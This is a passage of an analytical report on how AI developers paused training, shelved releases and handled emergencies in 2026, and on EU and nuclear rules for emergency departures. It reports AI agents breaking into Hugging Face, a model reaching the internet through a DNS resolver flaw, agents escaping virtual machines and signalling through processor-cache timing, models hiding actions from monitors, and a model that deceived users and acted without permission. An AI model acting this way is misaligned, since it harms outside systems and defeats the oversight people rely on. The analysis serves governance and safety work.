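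Astra was as dangerous as OpenAI feared, but one correct guess doesn't show that the policy is well calibrated. Developers who act early will take some precautions that prove needless, so if precautionary classifications are nearly always right, developers are probably making them too late.

### The training pauses

On 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI's security team opened an incident over its agents' activity, the company later reported. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced the pause on 18 August, in wording that suggests the two weeks were already over. If so, the pause had begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

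Much of OpenAI's research continued. The company reviewed its paused workloads one at a time, restarting some under new controls and changing the rest before restarting them. It prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to the more secure environments. This matters because a blanket pause can also stop the research that staff need to end the pause safely.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. On 18 August it said it wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment on smaller runs before going ahead. It restarted the large run on 28 August, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say what the smaller runs had shown about alignment. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evidence met the original condition or OpenAI settled for better security.

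The improvements weren't enough to stop a research model from getting online on 20 September. The model was stuck on a search task and used a fault in a DNS resolver, which looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet and consult a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news article *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

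Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems by reaching the live internet, crossing an internal security boundary, or contacting agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The agents escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to contain them, by combining several software flaws. Some also found a way to send messages without a network, by changing what was in a processor's cache and measuring how long the data took to load.

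After July, OpenAI had left some internet connections open for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had tested its research environments during the August pause, so those tests had either missed these routes or not covered them. The length of a pause is therefore a poor guide to its value, because eleven days of determined attacks can reveal more than two weeks of checking whether staff have installed the agreed controls.

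OpenAI said it restarted because its agents hadn't found a route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, and Infobae reports that its agents discovered far fewer new ones as the campaign went on. This is decent evidence that the easy flaws were running out, although a more capable model might find others.

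The September pause also changed the routine. According to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI has added large-scale attacks by its own agents to the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed. It has also kept live internet access off during this training, and its models practise on a stored copy of the web instead. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until it judges its safeguards adequate.

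Anthropic also interrupted some of its work. In late July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In October it stopped giving its most capable models internet access during training, about two weeks before OpenAI announced the same change.

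Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks but said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zvi, who quotes the interview, also reports that Sam Altman described the decision as the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

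Altman may be right that this wasn't a departure. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as its predecessor but less honest, staff might have been unable to show that its safeguards were sufficient, because those safeguards include the model's own good conduct. The standard evaluation would then have worked as intended.

The decision to hold the model still contrasts sharply with the GPT-4o update of 2025, when the main warning was the testers' vague unease. In 2026, the company had tests for deception and overreach, and it acted on the results before users saw the model. It hopes to train later models from the same base, so the hold applies only to this version.

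The table gives the earliest known warning for each decision. "Unclear" marks details that the companies' public statements don't specify or that news reports don't establish.

| Decision | Trigger | First known warning | Action | Condition for relaxing or resuming | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Help with weapons not ruled out | February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Evidence that the model is below the threshold | Chief executive and RSO |
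| High rating for ChatGPT agent | Help with biological weapons not ruled out | June 2025 or earlier | 17 July 2025 | Unclear | Leadership, advised by SAG, under OpenAI's rules |
| Sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | Research threshold hard to rule out | November 2025 or earlier | 10 February 2026 | None, as nothing was on hold | Unclear |
| Stricter controls for Astra | Critical cyber capability not ruled out | Early August 2026 | 6–7 August | Each paused activity must meet the new controls | Leadership, advised by SAG, under OpenAI's rules |
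| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Attack on Hugging Face | 5 July 2026 | Probably by 4 August | Safer environments and wider monitoring | Unclear |
| OpenAI's delayed largest run | The attack and Astra's test results | 5 July 2026 | On hold by 18 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Unclear |
| Anthropic's suspended tests and training environments | Apparently, break-ins during tests | July 2026 or earlier | By 31 August | Unclear | Unclear |
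| OpenAI's 11-day halt | Model reached the internet | 20 September 2026 | 20 September | Stronger containment, tested by attacking agents | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Deception and overreach in tests | Unclear | Late September 2026 | Further training for a new version | Unclear |

### Does precaution replace measurement?

A company that already treats a model as dangerous has less reason to find out whether it is. Users may then face needless restrictions, such as filters that block ordinary questions from biologists. The company also learns less about which of its tests predict real danger, so its next decision is harder.

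Astra is the best counterexample, because OpenAI kept testing and had an answer within four weeks. The precautions already in place made this testing safer. A precautionary classification also covers only one level of danger. Anthropic still had to show that Opus 4 didn't need the stricter protections of ASL-4, and a model that OpenAI treats as High might turn out to be Critical.

The objection is stronger when a company applies precaution to only some abilities, because a cautious assumption about one ability doesn't remove the need to measure another. OpenAI, for example, applied precaution to GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability but not to its autonomy.

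OpenAI has since proposed setting some thresholds by general ability. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models passed each successive level. OpenAI suggests setting the levels with tests such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

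Under this rule, the duty to provide safeguards would apply without anyone having to show whether a particular model was dangerous. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. Perplexity might work as an early trigger for safeguards, but developers would still need to test for specific dangers.

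### Are holds cheap for the company in the lead?

A company with the best model on the market loses less by waiting. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up with Claude Opus 5.5. He argued that Anthropic could wait because it had a clear edge. If so, we can learn little from a hold about what a company would do if it were behind.

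OpenAI's holds don't fit this explanation very well. According to Zvi, OpenAI shelved its new model when Anthropic was ahead. OpenAI said the September halt hurt it competitively, and that the August changes had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Eleven days is a significant delay for a company that was planning a new version within weeks of the last one.

On the other hand, OpenAI had released Astra less than a month before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it still had a strong new product to sell. Releasing a model that misleads users about what it has done might also have lost OpenAI customers. A warning about hacking ability can even help sales, since customers might take a Critical rating as a sign of quality, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber-defence as a crucial source of revenue.

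Holding back a release can prevent harm even when the developer loses little by waiting. The size of the loss matters mainly when people use past holds to predict whether developers will hold back releases in the future. A hold that let a competitor take a lasting lead would be a better basis for that prediction, but none of these cases clearly had that result.

### How much can outsiders check?

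The companies themselves announced most of these holds and chose which dates and reasons to give, whereas journalists, witnesses and watchdogs uncovered most of the known cases of shortened or skipped evaluation. Companies have little reason to publicise a hold that an employee proposed and a manager rejected. The public record could therefore make developers look more cautious than they are.

Outsiders have confirmed a few details. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This supports OpenAI's account of the delay but does not confirm its account of the test results.

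METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, looked inside OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The lack of verification matters because OpenAI's case for resuming training in October rested partly on claims about monitoring.

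The companies have also published embarrassing facts, such as the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in services OpenAI had kept running after July. This makes their accounts more believable, but a company that expects a leak or a lawsuit has reasons to disclose bad news first. It can also be honest about a flaw while leaving out who knew of it and when.

The assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November may be able to check more. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has a team of six there for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.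 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation rule will matter most when assessors try to find out who asked for a hold and who turned it down, because the evidence may exist only in employees' memories.

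## How do emergency pathways and contingency plans work?

An AI developer can face two kinds of emergency. It may have to stop a model quickly because the model turns out to be dangerous during training or use. Or it may urgently want to release something, such as a fix for a serious fault, before it has finished testing. Only the second calls for a downward departure, because a developer can switch a model off without test results, but releasing a fix early means relying on less evidence than its rules normally require.

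An emergency pathway is a shortened decision process for cases in which normal review would be too slow. A contingency plan, made before release, sets out what staff will do if a serious problem appears later. Almost all of OpenAI's published pathways are meant for stopping a danger. Anthropic has proposed a faster process for some repairs but hasn't explained which tests those repairs could skip.

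### OpenAI's fast track

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the Preparedness team request a "fast track" in the rare case that a severe risk developed rapidly, for instance because staff had learned something new about a model's safety. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would then process the team's report urgently, and its chair would coordinate with the company's leadership on any immediate reaction. The team normally reported monthly, so a discovery made just after one report might otherwise have waited four weeks for the next.

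OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical case in which staff find a much better way of prompting a model, and new projections suggest that the next model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. SAG and the chief executive accept the evidence. OpenAI then stops developing the model until it has safeguards and tighter security in place, and an outside auditor checks the result before development reaches the Critical stage. Because this example assumes six months' notice, a procedure designed for it might not help much if a model were already attacking someone's computers.

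The April 2025 version of the clause is almost identical, but OpenAI replaced "the Preparedness team" with "we". This may let more people request a fast track, but no particular team is now responsible for requesting one.

The clause also sets no deadline for the review, so "urgently" could mean an hour or a week, and it names no deputy in case the chair is unavailable. OpenAI's promise to document SAG's decisions doesn't clearly cover what the chair and leadership agree on in the meantime. Nobody has to review the emergency decision afterwards or decide when the emergency is over, although the board's safety committee could ask for a report.

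The fast track also covers only risks of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. The sycophantic GPT-4o update probably wouldn't have qualified, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's leaders can act without SAG at any time, so they don't need the fast track to stop a model. Its main use is to get them SAG's advice before they decide.

A repaired model could also benefit, since SAG might read its Safeguards Report sooner. But the model would still have to go through whatever tests the framework requires, and those tests, such as a three-week laboratory study, would take just as long.

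### When would a developer need to release a fix early?

A developer can often do something safer than releasing an untested repair, such as restoring an older version of the model. Suppose a fault does 10 units of harm a day and testing the repaired model would take four days, so waiting would do 40 units of harm. There is a 5% chance that the repair has introduced a new fault, which the tests would catch but which would do 500 units of harm if the repair were released untested. The expected harm from skipping the tests is therefore 25 units, and if the only choices are to wait or to release the repair untested, the developer should release it at once. But if the developer can restore an older version that does only 2 units of harm a day, the harm over the four days falls to 8 units, so it should restore that version and finish the tests.

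OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4o when it restored the previous version instead of rushing out a retrained model. The new instructions it gave the model in the meantime were also a hurried change, but OpenAI could easily undo them.

The case for releasing early is stronger when there is no safe version to go back to, or when withdrawing the model would hurt people. For example, a company using a model to fight off a cyberattack might be worse off with no model than with a hastily repaired one. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model and can only hope that people install the repair.

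Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) comes closest to a published pathway for urgent fixes. The post proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, which Anthropic was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would consider how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people can get hold of it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

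"Preliminary" suggests that Anthropic could deploy these measures before fully testing them, but Anthropic didn't specify which tests could wait or for how long. It also set a high bar for using them, since its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Staff who had to confirm such an attack before acting would often be too late, so I would let them deploy easily reversible measures on suspicion, such as blocking a category of requests for a day.

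### Stop unless the alarm is false

OpenAI's August 2026 rule for monitoring alarms works on a much shorter timescale than the fast track. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If the alarm is highest-priority, meaning it concerns a critical security boundary, staff must clear it or pause the activity within 30 minutes of the alert. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), based on a briefing for reporters, gives the same two limits.

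So a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the monitoring detects it. Both limits are a little loosely worded, since OpenAI only aims for the first and expects its staff to meet the second. The time also starts counting only when the monitoring detects a problem, so a run with an undetected problem can continue indefinitely without breaking the rule.

The second limit reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring the people who want to continue to show that nothing is wrong. To see how much difference this makes, suppose 10 of the 200 highest-priority alarms each month are real. Within half an hour, staff can prove that 80% of the false alarms are false and that 40% of the real ones are real, and they never mistake one for the other.

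| Rule | Real alarms that lead to a pause | False alarms that lead to a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Pause unless staff prove the alarm false | 10 of 10 | 38 of 190 |
| Continue unless staff prove the alarm real | 4 of 10 | 0 of 190 |

OpenAI's rule would catch six more real problems than the opposite rule, but it would add 38 needless pauses. It is worth having if missing a real problem is more than about 6.3 times as bad as a needless pause (38 ÷ 6). That condition seems easy to meet in training, because a needless pause wastes some computing time and annoys researchers, while a missed problem might mean a break-in at another company.

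OpenAI applies this monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its Preparedness Framework is less strict about released products. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't commit to suspending the product during the review. There is some reason for the difference, since a needless pause is more disruptive when millions of people are using a model. But a real fault can also do more harm in that case, and OpenAI could at least set a time limit for the review.

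Much depends on what evidence staff accept as conclusive when they review an alarm. They might read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working on a problem. According to Fortune, research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told reporters that the company knew about the risk and had designed its training to reduce it. Even so, staff shouldn't clear an alarm solely because the model gives an innocent explanation.

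OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams together but doesn't say what happens if they disagree. If the research team thinks an alarm is false and the security team isn't sure, nobody has conclusively shown that it is false, so on a natural reading they should pause the experiment. It would be better to write this down, because the people who disagree may include the person running the experiment.

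The September incident, in which a research model reached the internet, was an early test of the rule. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that someone began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitoring raised it, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Reaching the internet looks like a clear case of crossing a critical security boundary. If OpenAI classified the alert that way, it paused the run about two hours late.

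OpenAI has also made it faster to carry out a decision to stop. IT之家 reports that a central control can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. The faster control helps only if someone is willing to use it, and 35 seconds is only about 2% of the half hour that staff have to decide. In September, the slow part was evidently somewhere between a person looking at the alert and the run stopping.

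### What does a contingency plan have to settle?

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams applied contingency planning to AI in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), drawing on how other industries, especially cybersecurity, respond to incidents. They started from the possibility that testing before release will sometimes fail, either because a developer misses a danger or because a model becomes dangerous later, for example when users find new ways of using it. The developer then needs options between doing nothing and shutting the model down, such as cutting off particular users, limiting how much anyone can use the model, removing a feature, or forbidding certain uses.

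They also recommended that developers agree on these measures with their business customers in advance. A hospital that has built a model into its booking system needs to know that the model might be unavailable for a day, and the developer needs to know before an emergency whether its contract allows this. Their approach depends on the developer still controlling access, so it is largely useless for models whose weights are public.

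Suppose a developer updates a model that answers patients' questions, and the new version sometimes recommends dangerous doses of medicine. A good plan would already specify what triggers an emergency response, perhaps one confirmed dangerous answer or ten similar complaints within an hour. It would authorise the manager on duty to act without the chief executive's approval. The manager might first block questions about doses, then switch everyone to the previous version, which the developer has kept ready. The manager would tell the hospitals using the model within an hour and the regulator within a day. The new version would return only after it passed a test that included the questions it had got wrong and someone who hadn't worked on the repair approved the result.

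Keeping the previous version of a model ready costs money because it occupies servers that could be used for other work. If the developer doesn't keep it ready, restoring it may take much longer than deciding to restore it. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o.

OpenAI summarises its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its Frontier Governance Framework. The table compares the public parts of that plan and of the Preparedness Framework with what a contingency plan needs.

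| Element | What staff need to know in advance | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events start the plan, and how much evidence is enough | It has procedures for identifying incidents and rating their severity, but gives no thresholds |
| Authorised person | Who can restrict or withdraw the model, including at night | Response teams can contain an incident; it names no role with authority to withdraw a model |
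| Fallback version | What replaces the model, and how quickly | It requires rollback procedures for changes to its systems, for High models |
| Access limits | Which users or features to restrict first | It lists limits on use and blocked accounts as possible safeguards |
| Notice | Whom to tell, and by when | It will meet legal deadlines and consider other outreach; it makes no specific promise to users |
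| Restoring service | Which tests the model must pass, and who signs off | It gives no general test |

The full plan may well fill some of these gaps. A company has good reasons not to publish its staff's phone numbers or the exact number of complaints that would trigger a shutdown, because pranksters could exploit them. But it could safely publish the time limits and job titles, and outsiders could then check whether it had kept to them.

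OpenAI accepts warnings from many sources, including its own monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, which is sensible because outsiders may notice a problem first. It promises to address the root causes of an incident, but says only that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". OpenAI has since given investigations more prominence, making the investigation of misalignment incidents one of three main topics in its September 2026 guidelines for safety cases, alongside technical safeguards and operational practices.

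### Drills

A written plan can't show staff whether they would follow it. OpenAI seemed to recognise this in 2023, when it wrote that SAG would call for safety drills, recommending at least one a year. The drills would help staff practise their default responses to emergencies and build "muscle memory". They were also meant to test how well those responses would hold up under business and cultural pressures at OpenAI.

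In the change log for the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it was "deprioritizing" drills in favour of continuously red-teaming its safeguards, which it called a more durable approach. OpenAI may still hold drills, but the framework no longer sets a yearly minimum.

Red-teaming doesn't replace a drill, because it doesn't test how staff would respond in an emergency. A red-teamer might show that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, but not whether the manager on duty knows he is allowed to take a popular product offline, or would dare to. OpenAI originally wanted to test these business and cultural pressures, and they probably matter more now that its safety rules depend on staff making a decision within 30 minutes.

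A realistic drill wouldn't need many resources. OpenAI could send a fake highest-priority alarm at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, without warning the people on call, and measure how long they took to answer, decide what to do and stop a harmless training run. It could then check whether they could restart the run safely. If OpenAI had run this drill in August, it might have exposed the delay that followed the real alarm in September.

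OpenAI's staff may still need an annual exercise, although the best argument against drills is that they now get plenty of practice on the job. Everyday alarms are mostly minor or false, and people who have cleared a hundred false alarms may have become worse at recognising a real one. Staff would also get little practice at rare tasks such as withdrawing a flagship model or telephoning a foreign government.

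### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident was a failure of both detection and notification. OpenAI's security team first had concerns on 5 July 2026, but its agents kept running and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, 15 days after the first concerns, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

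OpenAI was therefore too late to warn Hugging Face, which had found the attack on its own. OpenAI's incident plan starts when somebody identifies an incident, so a well-rehearsed response team or a fast off switch would have been of little use while the company didn't know what its agents were doing.

OpenAI responded better once it understood what had happened. It paused the models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way of running code, so researchers had something to work with while it reviewed the rest. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still waiting for the new security measures.

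OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity to see whether its new monitoring would have caught it. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Staff are allowed half an hour to clear an alarm, which would have left more than a day before the break-in.

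This is encouraging, but a replay is an easy test because OpenAI knew what the monitoring had to find and may have improved the system with this incident in mind. The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms staff would have faced that week, or whether they would have stopped the agents. In July, staff had a warning six days before the attack and didn't stop the agents. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had planned it. Detection worked well in that case, but the pause was slow.

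### Telling Australia

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, a wave of similar admissions followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. A developer in this position has to decide when to tell a government that has no role in the developer's safety reviews and may not know about the incident.

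OpenAI's published plan gives a victim like this little assurance of a prompt warning. OpenAI promises to report to the authorities by any legal deadline, and it names only Californian and European laws. It considers whether contacting anyone else is "advisable". Even for legally required reports, it describes drawing on information from both the investigation and the repairs. This description does not require a quick first message to the owner of the affected system.

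The owner needs that message much sooner than a regulator needs a full report. It might have to change passwords, check whether anyone has taken personal data, or fix the vulnerability before someone else finds it. A mistaken warning might waste an afternoon of its time. The formula from the earlier discussion of holds, p = B/(B + L), works here too, with B as the harm from a needless warning and L as the harm from a late one. If L is 50 times B, the developer should warn the owner as soon as it thinks there is a 2% chance that its model got in.

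A developer might worry that an early warning will turn out to be wrong, frighten people or create legal trouble. It can address most of these concerns by saying plainly what it doesn't yet know. "One of our models may have entered your system on Tuesday, and we are still checking" is an adequate first notice. The developer can send the causes and exact dates later.

OpenAI has taken a step towards more regular disclosure. In September, Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reported that the company had described six cases in which unreleased models misbehaved, for instance by hiding errors, misusing credentials or moving files online. This helps the public understand what goes wrong, but the owner of a system shouldn't have to learn of a break-in from a public report. A contingency plan therefore needs a separate deadline for telling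 the people affected.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the third case, the order to stop came from the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners who do defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic doesn't say which agency issued the order. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

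The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the episode as the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

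Anthropic stopped the model very quickly but did badly at limiting the damage to users, because it had no access limit that fitted the order and could only serve everyone or nobody. A developer that had already verified the nationality of some of its customers could have kept the model running for them. Having a small group of users seems to have helped with Mythos 5. A set of US organisations got it back after the government approved it on 26 June, several days before the general return. Collecting proof of nationality from every user would be intrusive, though, and few developers would have predicted in early June that they might need it.

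In practice, Anthropic did have a clear condition for restoring service, even if no plan had set it in advance. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Because the model was already offline, Anthropic had no reason to rush the filter out untested. The older Claude Opus 4.8 now answers the requests that the filter blocks, so users have a fallback for individual requests as well as for a whole model. However, the new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

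It is doubtful that the emergency justified suspending Fable 5 for 19 days. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The jailbreak would therefore score low on Anthropic's proposed severity scale for what it added to existing tools. If Anthropic is right, the suspension took very little away from an attacker. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government may have had information or concerns that it didn't share.

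The government also may not have known on 12 June how the other models would perform. Stopping first and investigating afterwards can be reasonable when the potential harm is large, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows the same logic. The order and the rule differ in what happens after the stop. Testing a few older models on the same vulnerabilities sounds like a few days' work at most, so a temporary order with a fixed date for reviewing the comparison might have protected the public just as well and restored access much sooner.

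### A nuclear rule for emergencies

An American nuclear power plant's licence comes with conditions and technical specifications that limit how its operators may run it. Because following these rules could be dangerous in an emergency, a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows operators to take reasonable action that departs from them in one. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection may be immediately apparent.

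At an operating reactor, a licensed senior operator or someone more senior must approve an emergency action before anyone takes it. If the action departs from the technical specifications, the plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as soon as practical and within an hour, then send a written report within 60 days. Some laws let an authority permit an emergency departure, but under this rule the operators can act without first asking the regulator.

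The burden of proof is realistic for an emergency, because the operator doesn't have to prove that following the rules would have led to an accident, which she could hardly do in a few minutes. But she can't use the rule to keep to a schedule or save money, and somebody will check her reasoning soon afterwards. OpenAI's fast track has a similar trigger, but it sets no minimum qualification for the person who acts and requires neither a one-hour report nor a written account for an outside body.

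An AI developer could adopt a version of this for urgent repairs. The engineer in charge could release a repair before the usual tests if people needed immediate protection and no tested alternative would provide it. She would record why, tell SAG or its equivalent within the hour, and have the missing tests run as soon as possible. The condition about alternatives would rule out most untested releases, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually restrict it, restore an older version or switch it off. The rule wouldn't allow a product manager to skip tests to release a new feature before a competitor.

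The comparison has limits. Nuclear operators train for emergencies on simulators and understand their plant's physics well, but nobody can fully predict how a change to an AI model will affect its behaviour. A faulty repair to a model might also reach hundreds of millions of people within minutes, whereas a nuclear operator departs from the rules at only one plant. An engineer could reduce this risk by releasing the repair first to the users in the most danger without it, and to everyone else only after the tests are finished.

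## When does the law allow release or use before the usual evaluation is finished?

The American nuclear rule lets operators act first and report afterwards. European and American rules on AI also contain exceptions, but most require advance approval. These rules usually specify who can grant an exception and what that person must conclude first. OpenAI and Anthropic have published very little on either point.

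Of the four sets of rules below, only the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies have signed, applies directly to companies releasing frontier models. The EU's AI Act has a separate exception for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for ranking job applicants or emergency patients. The two American rules cover the government's own use of AI, one in civilian agencies and the other in weapons.

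### Article 46 of the EU's AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the EU AI Act's requirements. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority, the regulator for products on sale, can authorise a particular system before this assessment is finished. The authority needs a justified request and exceptional reasons of public security, human life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets, so a competitor's product launch wouldn't qualify.

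The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Article 46 therefore lets a provider finish the assessment late, but doesn't waive the requirements themselves. Reaching this conclusion in an emergency is difficult because the unfinished assessment would normally supply much of the evidence. The Act doesn't specify how sure the authority has to be.

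An authorisation is valid only in the country that issued it, and only for a limited period while the assessment continues. The Act sets no maximum number of days, but it requires the assessment to be completed "without undue delay".

The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states of the authorisation, and they have 15 days to object. If nobody does, the authorisation counts as justified. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the authority must withdraw it. Nothing in Article 46 suspends the authorisation in the meantime, so by default the system stays in use.

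In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without authorisation, either for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results.

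The duty to discard results should discourage weak claims of urgency. If police identify a suspect with an unassessed face-recognition system and the regulator refuses authorisation, they must discard the match. But they may already have arrested the suspect and held him overnight, which deleting the match can't undo.

### Does Article 46 apply yet?

Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but hardly anyone needs it yet, because the assessments that providers could ask permission to skip are not yet compulsory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that classify systems as high-risk and require providers to have them assessed. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation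 did not amend or postpone Article 46 itself.

The postponement will probably excuse far more systems from assessment than Article 46 will, without anyone having to justify any of them. The EU postponed mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. That is a fair reason not to enforce an assessment, but it doesn't show whether a particular system is safe.

The deadline also gives developers a reason to release systems early. A listed system that is on the market by 2 December 2027 generally escapes the new duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company with a nearly finished recruitment tool could avoid a lot of work by releasing it in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

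### Similar models and late reports

The EU didn't postpone its rules for general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most capable of these models. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The code requires less of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full risk assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. It then has to show three things about the new model:

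- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- It has no other known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk.

Developers make this comparison separately for each kind of risk, so a new model might count as similarly safe with regard to biological weapons but not hacking.

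The main benefit is that the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, though it must still evaluate the model itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may also be able to skip publishing a summary of its safety report.

This approach makes sense for a smaller or slightly revised copy of a tested model, since repeating months of outside testing would probably reveal little. But the developer makes the comparison, and it uses quick benchmarks to decide whether the model needs more extensive scrutiny. Outside evaluators are most useful when a model has a danger that the benchmarks miss, and in that case the benchmark results would wrongly indicate that outside evaluation is unnecessary.

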